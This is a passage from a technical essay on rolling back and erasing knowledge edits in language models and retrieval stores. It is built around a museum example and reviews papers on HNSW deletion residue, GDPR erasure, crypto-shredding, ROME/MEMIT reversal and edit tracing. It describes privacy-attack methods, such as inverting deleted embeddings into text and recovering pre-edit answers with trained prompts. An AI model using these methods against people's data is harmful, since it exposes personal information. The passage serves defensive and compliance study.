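*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) claims that a record can keep influencing searches after the index has correctly stopped returning it. Many large stores use an approximate index called HNSW, which links each record to some of its nearest neighbours and follows these links to find good matches. Adding a record changes the links around it, and deleting the record may not restore them. If it doesn't, deletion by identifier would fail the never-inserted standard even for a record with no duplicates or descendants.

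They tested 18 target records in a database of 500 invented personal records, with three random starting points, for 54 trials. For each target, they found a query that ranked it first, deleted the record, and ran the query again. They measured centroid drift, the distance between the average vectors of the top five results before and after the deletion. The median drift was 0.1522. As a control, they deleted a similar record that had not been in the top five, and the median drift was 0.0412. The drift was larger for the target in 53 of the 54 pairs.

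The comparison is uneven, because deleting a record from the top five has to change the top five. Another record takes its place, and the average moves even if the index has kept no trace of the target. The vectors all have length 1, so if the other four results stay the same, the drift is

√(2 − 2c) / 5,

where c is the cosine similarity between the deleted record and its replacement. A similarity of 0.71 gives a drift of 0.152. An ordinary replacement by a moderately similar record would therefore be enough to produce the published figure.

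The right comparison is with an index that never contained the target. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define complete erasure this way, but they use the control instead because, they argue, nobody can observe such an index in a deployed system. However, their main test ran on a local database, where they could have built one. They came close when they tested possible remedies by rebuilding the whole index without the deleted records. They repeated the queries and again found a drift of 0.1522.

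They interpret this as evidence that even a full rebuild cannot remove the record's influence, but it is better evidence against that claim. An index built only from the surviving records has no links left over from the deleted one, so something else must have caused the drift they measured. The obvious cause is the deleted record's absence from the results. Their proposed repair restores the old links and reduced the drift to 0.0012, which is hard to explain for the same reason. If only one of the five results changed, its replacement would have to be almost identical to the deleted record.

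In an exact search, deleting a record from outside the top five would not change the top five, so the control result, a drift of 0.0412, may reflect a real effect of the approximate index. An operator could check this by building a second index from the surviving records, in the original order and with the same random settings, and sending both indexes the same queries. A store with only a few thousand edits can avoid the problem by comparing each question with every record, as SERAC does.

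## Erasing the content of a removed edit

After a faithful rollback of edit 3, the café's opening time may still be in the system's files, which does no harm. Suppose, though, that a staff member adds edit 5, which answers "Where can I write to Anna Weber, the guide?" with her home address, and Weber asks the museum to remove it. A rollback stops visitors from getting the address, but anyone who can open the files may still find it.

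### What Article 17 requires

In Europe, her request may have legal force. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right to have an organization erase personal data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. Anna might argue that the museum no longer needs the address, or that she has withdrawn her consent. There are also five exceptions, including for data that another law requires the organization to keep or that it needs for a legal claim.

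Article 18 lets a person demand something closer to a rollback in some cases, such as while an organization checks whether disputed data are accurate. The organization must then store the data but stop using them for most purposes. The law therefore treats disuse and erasure as separate duties, and deactivating edit 5 fulfils only the first. Under Article 19, the museum must also tell anyone it gave the address to, such as a tour company, that the address has been erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

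Article 17 doesn't define erasure in technical terms or mention backups. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues write in *Ghost Vectors* (2026) that erasure must be "verifiable and irreversible" and extend to backups, citing Guidelines 05/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. That citation is doubtful, because the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists those guidelines as covering search engines, with only some relevance to other organizations. The 2026 document does recommend that organizations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it, but its recommendations are not binding.

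### Where copies remain

Deleting edit 5 from a text store can leave its content in many places:

| Place | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Search index | The record's vector, if the index only marks it as deleted |
| Free database pages | The text, until the database reuses the space |
| Backups | Everything in the store on the day of the backup |
| Caches | Recent answers, prompts and vectors |
| History tables | Earlier versions of the text |
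| Edit log | The question and both answers |
| Traces | The retrieved text and the full prompt |

With an adapter bank, the trained module may also remain.

The log can contain Anna's home address twice. If someone later replaced edit 5 with the museum's office address, the entry for the new edit includes her home address as the old answer. An operator who clears only the entry for edit 5 will leave this second copy in the log.

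Some software makes new copies of data when deleting it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) examined version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory system for AI agents. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into a history table. They gave mem0 six messages that contained three secrets. It wrote 11 memories from the messages, and they deleted the three that matched the secrets. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but the files of both the history table and the database behind the vector store still contained all three secrets.

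### What deleted vectors can reveal

Deleting the text may not be enough either, because most text stores also keep an embedding of each record, a vector that represents its meaning. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested three vector stores that use HNSW indexes by putting 5,000 Wikipedia records into each and deleting 10%.

ChromaDB gave the clearest result. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still readable in the index file and matched the originals almost exactly. The FAISS index type the researchers used has no delete function, so the vectors stayed by design. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect because the researchers couldn't read its file format. Its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which is consistent with the vectors remaining, but a store that records deletions first and removes the data later would also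 grow.

They then used a published model to turn deleted vectors back into text. The overlap scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the original text reappears in the same order.

| Deleted records | Number | Overlap | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 ± 0.07 | Not reported |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 ± 0.062 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of locations |
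| Invented clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 ± 0.04 | 49.9% of surnames (interval 46.8–53.0%), 28.0% of diagnoses (25.2–30.8%) |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | About 0.005 | Almost no text |

The overlap score of 0.207 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.073, not with zero. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured that baseline after adding enough noise to the Wikipedia vectors to destroy their meaning. The overlap stayed above zero because the model writes fluent, generic text whatever it receives. The recovered names and places are stronger evidence, although some could have come from general patterns in the data. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared in no remaining record, the model recovered a name or place in 9 cases (18%).

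The poor result on intensive-care notes may not last, since the overlap rose to 0.232 with a broader search and further training on medical text.

Anna's house number might be harder to recover than her name, since the model recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers. But someone could use a vector to check a guess. Ameur and colleagues compared deleted vectors with 100 candidate sentences that differed only in a five-digit number and an invented word. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of 35 secrets.

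All these results depend on access to the raw storage or a backup, which an intruder or an employee might have. A museum visitor who can only ask questions could not read the vectors.

### Destroying a key instead of the data

Finding and overwriting every copy of a record is difficult. If the system encrypts each record with a separate key before saving it anywhere, the operator can destroy that key instead. The copies in free pages and backups remain, but nobody can read them.

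Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version with one key per user for each period between deletion requests. Encrypting 500 deleted vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and signing a record of the event took about 3 more. Nothing could be recovered from the encrypted vectors. However, they stay in the index as noise, and the share of correct results among the top ten fell from 100% to 90.4%, so the operator should still remove them when convenient.

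The paper holds rebuilding the index to a stricter standard than its own method. It counts a rebuild as no protection because an intruder could have copied the old index beforehand. But its own method encrypts the vectors only when the deletion request arrives, so the same intruder could still read the copied vectors, as the paper acknowledges. To protect backups, the system has to encrypt each record before its first backup.

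The method also depends on destroying every copy of the key. Deleting a key from SQLite, a common database, can leave it in a free page, just as deleting text can. If a backup contains both the keys and the data, the content can still be decrypted. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in separate, secure hardware or overwriting them in memory. The operator signs the record, called "cryptographic proof", but it can't show that nobody kept a copy of the key.

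Encrypting edits with separate keys is of little use when the edits share an entry, as edits 1 and 2 share K1 in the museum's GRACE codebook. SoLA suits this method better because an operator could encrypt each module separately.

### Extending key destruction to derived records

Even in a text store, destroying edit 5's key doesn't erase the address from a summary stored under a different key. Ameur and colleagues measured this by planting 35 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations totalling 2,795 turns. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote 967 derived memories from those turns. The researchers then asked each system to forget the secrets and searched for them, acting as an attacker who had every file and all the current keys.

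| Method of deletion | Secrets leaked, out of 35 | Records erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| One key per record | 22 | 35 |
| One key per period | 22 | 35 |
| Linked keys, likely sources only | 3 | 56 |
| Linked keys, everything in the prompt | 0 | 526 |

A secret counted as leaked even if only its topic survived. With one key per record, the exact secret was still readable in 14 of the 22 cases. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, copied secrets more often. Of 71 secrets, 70 leaked after ordinary deletion, 67 with one key per record, and none with the strictest form of linked keys.

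The linked keys belong to their own system, Linera. It computes keys from a master secret S and a random label t for each record:

- original record: k = F(S, t)
- derived record: k = H(keys of all its sources, F(S, t))

F and H are functions whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the inputs. To forget a record, Linera replaces S with a "punctured" version, which can still compute F for every label except the forgotten one. Suppose the museum has a summary that the model wrote from edits 1, 3 and 5. The summary's key depends on all three edits' keys, so puncturing S at edit 5 makes both edit 5 and the summary unreadable, including old copies in backups. The operator doesn't have to find any of them. As with any key, this works only if no copy of the earlier S survives.

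The system also has to identify each record's sources. The safe rule is to count everything in the model's prompt as a source, as DeLLM does when it deletes descendants. Counting only the three most similar items erased far fewer records but leaked the topics of three secrets.

The safe rule erases a lot of harmless text. The 526 records in the table include the 35 secret turns, so about half of the 967 derived memories disappeared with them. Ameur and colleagues give a simple estimate of the loss. If a user forgets a random share p of the original turns, a memory that draws on f turns survives with probability

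(1 − p)^f

If each turn has a 1% chance of being forgotten (p = 1%), a memory based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 turns has 37%. In tests with the 7B model, forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote memories from four turns at a time.

Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving records mostly solves this problem. With whole-session summaries, the model's score on questions whose evidence had survived fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion, then returned to 27.9 after rewriting. With summaries of four-turn windows, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7 without rewriting. An edit store that summarizes its edits should therefore build each summary from a few edits.

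Linera doesn't hide the links between records or the records' sizes and creation times, so an intruder could learn that a forgotten record existed and how many others came from it. It also can't erase duplicates that people file independently, such as edit 2.

### A log that can restore an edit

Deciding whether to erase the content from the edit log is harder, because the log exists to preserve what the store no longer contains. But the log still serves most of that purpose after an erasure. The operator can rebuild the store without edit 5 from the content of all the other edits, and needs edit 5's content only to reverse a mistaken removal or to investigate what visitors were told.

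| What the log keeps | Can the operator restore the edit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hash and metadata | No | Someone can test guesses against the hash |
| Content encrypted under a separate key | Until the operator destroys the key | A surviving copy of the key exposes the content |
| Readable content for a fixed period | Until the period ends | Anna's address stays readable in the meantime |

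A hash is a short code computed from a text. If the log stores the hash instead of the text, an auditor can still confirm that a particular text is the one that was logged. Hashes give weak protection to short, predictable answers. If the answer is Anna's address and her town has 20,000 addresses, a computer can hash all of them almost instantly and find the match. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but the operator then has another key to protect and eventually destroy.

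The remaining metadata may also be personal data. The question in edit 5 contains Anna's name, and the museum could link even an identifier alone to her request. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that draft EDPB guidelines treat the same data as personal for an organization that can identify someone, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. In October 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, backed a new article on this point. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament had not begun, so the change was not law.

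A fixed retention period is easy to run, but an erasure request may arrive on the first day of that period. The EDPB reports that one national authority found it difficult to tell whether organizations that deleted data in stages over long periods were acting "without undue delay". An organization ordinarily has one month to handle a request and can extend that by two months.

Encrypting each edit's question and answers under a separate key is the best of the three options for personal data. The operator can restore a removed edit until there is a reason to destroy its key, and destroying the key also makes the copies in backups of the log unreadable. A retention period is still useful, so that the operator eventually destroys the keys of removed edits that nobody has asked about. A readable log is enough for opening times.

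The operator should also check old copies of the store. If they saved one after edit 5 to speed up later replays, it contains the address unless the store was encrypted. They should replace it with a copy built without edit 5.

Backups are harder to change, and the EDPB accepts that altering them may be unwise because an organization needs them intact after an attack. It expects such organizations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system they restore. Half of the authorities that responded to its survey had concerns about backups, and many of the 764 participating organizations had no specific procedure for them. The museum could keep a list of erased identifiers outside the backup. If it restored last month's store after an attack, the operator could use the list to remove E5 again before visitors could ask for Anna's address.

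### What the base model already knows

Erasing edit 5 from the store doesn't change the base model. If Anna's address was in the training data, the model may be able to produce it from its weights even after the operator has destroyed every other copy.

In that situation, removing an edit can do harm. Suppose the base model gave out Anna's home address, and the museum filed an edit to make it give the office address instead. The log would then contain her home address as the old answer. If the operator responded to her request by removing everything connected with her, including the edit, visitors would get her home address again. The operator should erase the old answer from the log and leave the edit in place.

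## How undoing an edit made in the weights compares

The museum's operator could instead have written the three corrections into the model's weights. People often describe such edits as hard to undo because there is no entry to delete. The difficulty depends on what the operator saved beforehand, and with the right records, undoing the edits can take a single subtraction.

### Subtracting a saved update

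ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is one of the best-known ways to edit weights. It changes one matrix W, in the MLP block of one layer, by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an input x, the new matrix gives Wx + u(v·x), so the edit adds more of u the more x overlaps with v. In GPT2-XL, storing u and v takes 8,000 numbers, compared with about 10.2 million (1,600 × 6,400) for the full matrix.

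An operator who saved u and v can undo the edit in one step:

W′ − uvᵀ = W

Subtracting the edit restores the original weights, apart from rounding errors. With three significant digits, for example, 9.96 + 0.07 rounds to 10.0, and subtracting 0.07 then gives 9.93 instead of 9.96. Computers keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller. The operator can avoid these errors by saving a copy of the matrix before the edit, which takes about 41 megabytes at four bytes per number.

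### Why subtraction fails for an early edit

Subtraction works for the latest edit. For an earlier one, it usually fails the never-inserted standard, because the later updates depend on it. Let k be the vector that the matrix receives for the edited fact, and t the output that ROME wants. For W′k to equal t, u has to be

u = (t − Wk) / (v·k)

W appears in this formula, and by the time of the third edit, W already contains the first two. Write W₀ for the original weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the three updates. Subtracting the first update from the edited model leaves

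W₀ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

If the operator had never made edit 1, the weights would be

W₀ + Δ₂* + Δ₃*

where the starred updates come from weights that never contained Δ₁.

In a simplified example that leaves out edit 2 and any effect of edit 3 on the museum question, suppose the matrix produced opening times directly. Edit 1 moves the museum's time from 11:00 to 10:00 and the café's half as far, from 11:00 to 10:30. Edit 3 then moves the café's time the remaining 90 minutes, to 09:00. If the operator later subtracts edit 1's update, the café's time goes back half an hour, to 09:30. If edit 1 had never been made, edit 3 would have moved the café's time the full two hours, to 09:00.

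The problem disappears if the first update doesn't affect the inputs of later edits, so that v₁·k₃ = 0 and the model's other calculations for edit 3 are also unchanged. Edits about unrelated subjects may nearly meet this condition, but edits about the museum and its café probably wouldn't.

The operator could instead compute every update from the original weights, so that updates could be subtracted exactly in any order. But the café's time would move by 30 minutes for edit 1 and another 120 for edit 3, ending at 08:30. Computing the edits in sequence avoids this error but makes them depend on each other. GRACE's shared radii create a similar dependence outside the weights.

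MEMIT (Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends ROME to many edits at once and spreads the change over several layers. It computes a batch of edits together, so the operator has no separate update to subtract to undo just one of them. MELO has the same problem with edits that share a block.

### OneEdit's cache and knowledge graph

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that saves updates for later use. A small language model turns each request into a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (museum, opening time, 10:00). OneEdit looks up the triple in a knowledge graph, a database of such triples. If the same triple is already there, OneEdit does nothing. If the graph has a different object for the same subject and relation, OneEdit subtracts the earlier edit's saved update, replaces the triple and makes the new edit. For methods such as ROME, its cache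 holds both the earlier parameters of the edited layers and the change the edit made to them.

At the museum, edits 1 and 2 should produce the same triple, so OneEdit would make only one change to the weights. This depends on the small model treating the two questions as equivalent. The operator would still need a log to know that two people had filed the correction.

OneEdit also adds edits that the operator didn't request. These can include the reverse of a fact, facts that follow from it, and facts close to it in the graph. In the main experiments, the number of generated triples was eight. The published procedure for replacing a fact rolls back the conflicting edit but doesn't mention these additions. If they stayed in the weights, they would cause the same trouble as derived records in a text store.

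Rolling back before editing again clearly reduces damage. In one test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, three users in turn changed the same fact:

| Method | Intended answer given | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.8% | 0.6% |
| MEMIT | 98.7% | 32.8% |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.2% | 98.3% |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method can "perfectly eliminate any previous edits". Apart from rounding, that is true of the latest edit, but the café example shows why it doesn't hold for an early edit in a long sequence. Reapplying a cached update has the same weakness, because the other weights may have changed since OneEdit computed it. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare a model after rollback with one that had never received the edit.

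### Replaying the edits from the original weights

An operator who kept the original weights and a complete log of edits can undo one edit by restoring those weights and repeating all the other edits, as with a codebook. This meets the never-inserted standard for any editing method, apart from random differences in training.

Replay can be slow. Zhang and colleagues report 26 seconds for three MEMIT edits on GPT-J, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, repeating 1,000 edits one at a time would take about two and a half hours. GRACE took about 18 seconds per edit in their tests, far longer than Hartvigsen and colleagues had reported, so the time evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

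Updates to the weights have to be recomputed during a replay because each depends on the weights before it, while most of a codebook's trained values don't need recomputing. Saved copies of the weights also take up far more space than copies of a codebook.

Edits can therefore be undone whether they are stored in the weights or outside them, but methods differ in how much work this takes and how much the edits depend on each other. Undoing an early GRACE edit may require a replay, as undoing an early ROME edit does, while undoing a SoLA edit does not.

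### Estimating an update that nobody saved

Sometimes an operator has an old copy of a model but no saved update. A method from the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems covers a similar case, though the paper behind it concerns training data rather than edits. The university's announcement, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* (Brachfeld, 2026), calls the method a "surgically precise rollback tool for AI memory".

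Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, want to remove the influence of particular documents from a trained model. They take a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from before the model saw the documents. They train this copy, with weights θ₀, on the documents alone to get new weights θ₁. The difference between the two, the forget vector, estimates what the documents did to the model. They subtract it from the finished model's weights θ:

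θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α controls how much to subtract. A second vector, trained on data to keep, can be added back to limit the damage.

This resembles subtracting a saved ROME update, except that the update here is an estimate. The documents may have affected the finished model differently, because other training came before and after them. Rezaei and colleagues found that checkpoints saved closer to the training on the documents worked better, although one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still help.

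Their aim is close to the never-inserted standard. One of their tests compares each answer with that of a model trained without the documents, with the true answer, and with several false ones. They report that the method is competitive with other unlearning methods and often better. They call the result an approximation, which is more cautious than "surgically precise".

This method might help if the museum's operator had trained the model on a visitor guide full of errors. For a single ROME edit, saving u and v would be simpler and more accurate.

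### Undoing an edit with a second edit

An operator who knows only the old answer can edit it back in. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested this on facts from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. They made an edit, then a second one with the old and new answers swapped. They used ROME, MEMIT and a simple method that fine-tunes one layer.

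The table gives the results in percent. The first two columns show how often the original answer again became more likely than the false one. The last two show how often the correct answer was the more likely one for neighbouring facts, which the edit should not have changed.

| Method and model | Original answer back | Back on rewordings | Neighbours correct after the edit | Neighbours correct after the reverse edit |
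|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.9 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9 | 97.9 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 98.9 | 96.2 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-J | 100 | 99.5 | 10.2 | 99.3 |

ROME and MEMIT edits are both largely reversible on the edited fact. The neighbour scores are harder to interpret because the results tables omit the original model's scores. The neighbours in CounterFact also tend to share the original answer. In one example, the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the neighbours are other French speakers. A reverse edit that made "French" more likely for everybody would score well on these neighbours. This may explain why the neighbour score jumps from 10.2% to 99.3% with fine-tuning.

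The reverse edit often moved the model slightly further from the original, as measured by perplexity on ordinary text. With fine-tuning, median perplexity was 2% above its original level after the edit and 8% above it after the reverse edit. With ROME, four of 1,000 edits made the model collapse, raising perplexity into the thousands or millions. The same four facts caused collapses in both models, and the reverse edit didn't repair any of the collapses. After one of these edits, which gave a false location for a place called Arthur, average perplexity was about 28,000, and the reverse edit raised it to about 18 million. Subtracting the saved update would have removed the cause. MEMIT caused no collapses.

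Caddeo and colleagues conclude that a reverse edit does not completely undo the original edit. They tested only one cycle of editing and reversing at a time, so they didn't measure what happens to other edits made in between. If the museum's edits 1 and 2 were both in the weights, reversing edit 1 this way would also override edit 2.

### Finding an edit without a log or the original weights

Someone who downloads a model may suspect that a previous owner edited it, but have neither a log nor the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what this person can learn from the edited weights alone. Their earlier work reversed edits made in a prompt, which leave the original model intact.

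One way to find an edit's new answer is to train part of the model to read it from the edited matrix. Researchers made hundreds of matrices, each with one known edit, and put them into the model one at a time. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could get the answer only from the matrix. The researchers trained other weights on 600 matrices until the model produced the right answer, then tested it on new ones.

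| Model | Answers found, familiar relations | Answers found, new relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

These figures are for ROME. In the museum example, the method might recover "10:00" from a matrix containing edit 1, but not the question. A GRACE codebook has the same limitation, but its labels cover every entry, while the method was tested only on matrices with one edit. The training examples also came from edits to the original model, so an investigator without that model would have to make them from the edited copy.

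### Removing the strongest components

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W′ = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + σ₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

Each part is a product of two vectors, like a ROME update, and the numbers σ rank the parts from strongest to weakest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so it should appear among the first few parts. In GPT2-XL, the first part was almost parallel to the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77, and in Llama-3-8B it was only 0.20, with the edit spread over several parts.

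The method deletes the first k parts and keeps the rest. The table shows how often the resulting model's next token matched the original model's, over 310 single edits.

| Model | Match after deleting one part | Best match (parts deleted) | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
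| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

The method is better at removing the new answer than at restoring the old one. With GPT-J, for example, only 2.3% of the edited answers remained, but 20% of the outputs still differed from the original. The best number of parts to delete also varies by model. The researchers found it by comparing the results with the original, which an investigator wouldn't have.

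Deleting parts can also help detect that someone edited a model. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 parts and had the models continue 100 unrelated texts. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per text with edited weights and 1.37 with the original ones. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B, with averages of 1.84 and 1.36.

The strongest parts may contain several edits, so deleting those parts can remove all of those edits. An operator who undid the café edit this way would probably lose the museum's opening time too.

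### Reversing some edits and keeping others

The method by Jiang and colleagues is meant to avoid this by changing the strongest parts instead of deleting them. It multiplies every number in their vectors by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates on the facts to be reversed. Because the original model is missing, the training target is the output of a model with all the strongest parts deleted. A penalty discourages changes at words other than the end of the subject's name, where methods such as ROME make their edits. The operator has to know which facts to reverse, but needs neither the original weights nor a list of the other edits.

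The main test reversed 50 of 100 edits. It compared the method with deleting the strongest parts and with re-editing, in which another weight editor, AlphaEdit, moves the selected facts towards the same target. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the next token still matched the edited model's on the kept edits, and the second is how often it matched the original model's on the reversed facts.

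| Edits | Gates: kept / reversed | Re-editing: kept / reversed | Deleting the strongest parts: kept / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 74% / 96% | 85% / 85% | 21% / 95% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 55% / 59% | 77% / 59% | 24% / 61% |
| ROME, GPT2-XL, zsRE | 77% / 97% | 47% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 49% / 47% | 47% / 38% | 4% / 57% |

The gates clearly keep more of the other edits than deletion does, but whether they keep more than re-editing depends on the dataset. On CounterFact, re-editing kept more in both settings shown. On zsRE, the gates kept far more with ROME and slightly more with MEMIT.

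Even the better results involve a lot of damage. With ROME on CounterFact, 74% means that about 13 of the 50 edits the operator wanted to keep no longer produced the same next token. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, about 22 of 50 no longer did.

Reversing one fact at a time has fewer side effects. On Llama-3-8B with SimIE, another weight-editing method, the gates left an average of 92.7% of the other edits unchanged, and re-editing left 98.9% unchanged. The selected fact returned to the original next token in 69% of cases with the gates and 72% with re-editing. An operator with a log and the original weights has no reason to accept these losses, so the method is mainly useful for models that come without either.

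### Old answers that survive an edit

These reversals work partly because editing the weights often leaves the old answer recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off a small share of the edited weights. The mask reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been trained on. When they applied it during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the methods they studied suppress retrieval of old knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

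Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered a model's pre-edit answers without changing its weights in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 trained vectors before a question. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts, using the known original answers and the original model's outputs, and tested them on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the next token matched the original model's in 80.07% of cases. The same vectors usually worked on models edited by a different method.

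A second version uses ordinary text and recovered 49.0% of the original next tokens. Finding the text requires access to a model's internals and a set of edits with known original answers, but once someone has found it, anyone could type it into a chat window.

MEMENTO also improved unedited models, raising the share of factual questions they answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Some of its success on edited models may therefore come from helping them recall facts in general. Baser and colleagues also caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the original knowledge is intact at any particular place in the model.

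The results suggest that editing the weights may not reliably erase information. If the operator edited the weights to replace a home address that the base model had learned, the right prompt might bring back the original. An edit store is no safer for erasure, because it leaves the base model unchanged.

The new answer can leak from edited weights too. If someone had written Anna's home address into the weights as edit 5, a person with a copy of the model might read part of it from the matrix. Subtracting the update would remove the address from the operator's copy, but not from the saved update, old checkpoints or copies others had downloaded.

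### Weights and stores side by side

In the table below, "log" means a complete, ordered edit log. For weights, codebooks and adapters, it also means that the operator kept the original model. "Erasure" covers only the content of the removed edit, not what the base model learned in training.

| Place of the edits | Log | Listing | Attribution | Rollback of one edit | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
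| Weights | No | Some new answers, in tests with one edit | No entry to trace | Approximate, with damage to other edits | No reliable way to confirm it |
| Weights | Yes | Complete | Replay without the edit and ask again | Exact by replay; subtraction is enough for the latest edit | Replay, then destroy old weights, saved updates and the log's copy |
| Text store | No | Current text, without its history | Retrieved text, then a removal test | Delete the record; replaced edits may be lost | Destroy the text, its vector and any derived records that the operator can find |
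| Text store | Yes | Complete | The same, with each edit's source | Delete the record and restore the edits it replaced | The same, with a record of sources, plus the log's copy |
| GRACE codebook | No | Answers, but not questions | A key that may serve several edits | Delete the key; nearby edits may change | Destroy the key, value and label, if the edit has its own |
| GRACE codebook | Yes | Complete | Replay without the edit and ask again | Exact by replay | Replay, then destroy old codebooks and the log's copy |
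| One adapter per edit (SoLA) | No | Number of modules, but not their content | The module for that edit | Delete the key | Destroy the key, the module and their copies |
| One adapter per edit (SoLA) | Yes | Complete | The module and the edit's source | Delete the key | The same, plus the log's copy |
| Shared adapters (MELO) | No | Number of blocks, but not their content | A block that may serve a whole batch | No clean way to remove one edit | Destroy the whole block, with the other edits in it |
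| Shared adapters (MELO) | Yes | Complete | Retrain without the edit and ask again | Retrain the block and rebuild the index | Retrain, then destroy the old block and the log's copy |

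## Checking a rollback and correcting a deployed model

A rollback can restore the answer to the edited question while damaging other answers, so repeating that question is not enough to check it. A fuller test is to ask the model four groups of questions and compare its answers with those it gives when using a store that never contained the edit.

### Four groups of questions

The first group contains the removed edit's question and several rewordings, including some not used during editing. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, tested their reversals of weight edits with paraphrases of the editing prompts.

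The second group contains the remaining edits, starting with those nearest to the removed one. Damage tends to be concentrated among these neighbours, and a random sample can miss it. Suppose a rollback breaks five of 1,000 remaining edits, all close neighbours of the removed one. A random sample of 300 has about a 17% chance of including none of the five, while a check of the 20 nearest edits would probably find them all. If the log is complete, the operator can test every edited question and sample only the rewordings.

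The third group contains questions whose answers follow from the removed edit, such as "Can I have breakfast in the café at 09:30?" These are the most likely to reveal a summary or other derived record that survived the rollback. The fourth contains unrelated questions, such as when the city library opens.

The table applies the test to the GRACE codebook in which the museum's three questions lay at 0, 1.5 and 2.4 on a line. The operator has removed edit 3 by deleting its key and has changed nothing else. (The breakfast and library answers are invented.)

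| Group | Question | Before the rollback | After deleting the key | Replay without edit 3 | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed edit | When does the museum café open? | 09:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Remaining edit | When does the museum open? | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Remaining edit | From what time can visitors enter the museum? | 09:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Follows from the removed edit | Can I have breakfast in the café at 09:30? | No | No | No | No |
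| Unrelated | When does the city library open? | 08:30 | 08:30 | 08:30 | 08:30 |

Only edit 2's question shows the fault. The breakfast answer was "No" even before the rollback, because GRACE doesn't apply an edit to other questions whose answers follow from it. This row would be more informative with a text store.

### What to compare the answers with

The base model is the wrong reference for checking the remaining edits, because it also answers 11:00 to edit 2's question and the comparison would miss the damage. The pre-rollback system is a poor reference too, because edit 3 had already displaced edit 2 and the replayed store's correct answer of 10:00 would count as a failure.

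Jiang and colleagues use both of these references, which suits an investigator with no log to replay but doesn't test the never-inserted standard.

An operator who has built a replayed store might as well deploy it. Comparing a rolled-back store with a replayed one is more useful for approving a quicker rollback procedure, such as deleting a key and restoring the logged radii. The operator can try the procedure on a sample of past edits in a test copy, compare each result with a replay, and use the procedure on the live system only if it passes.

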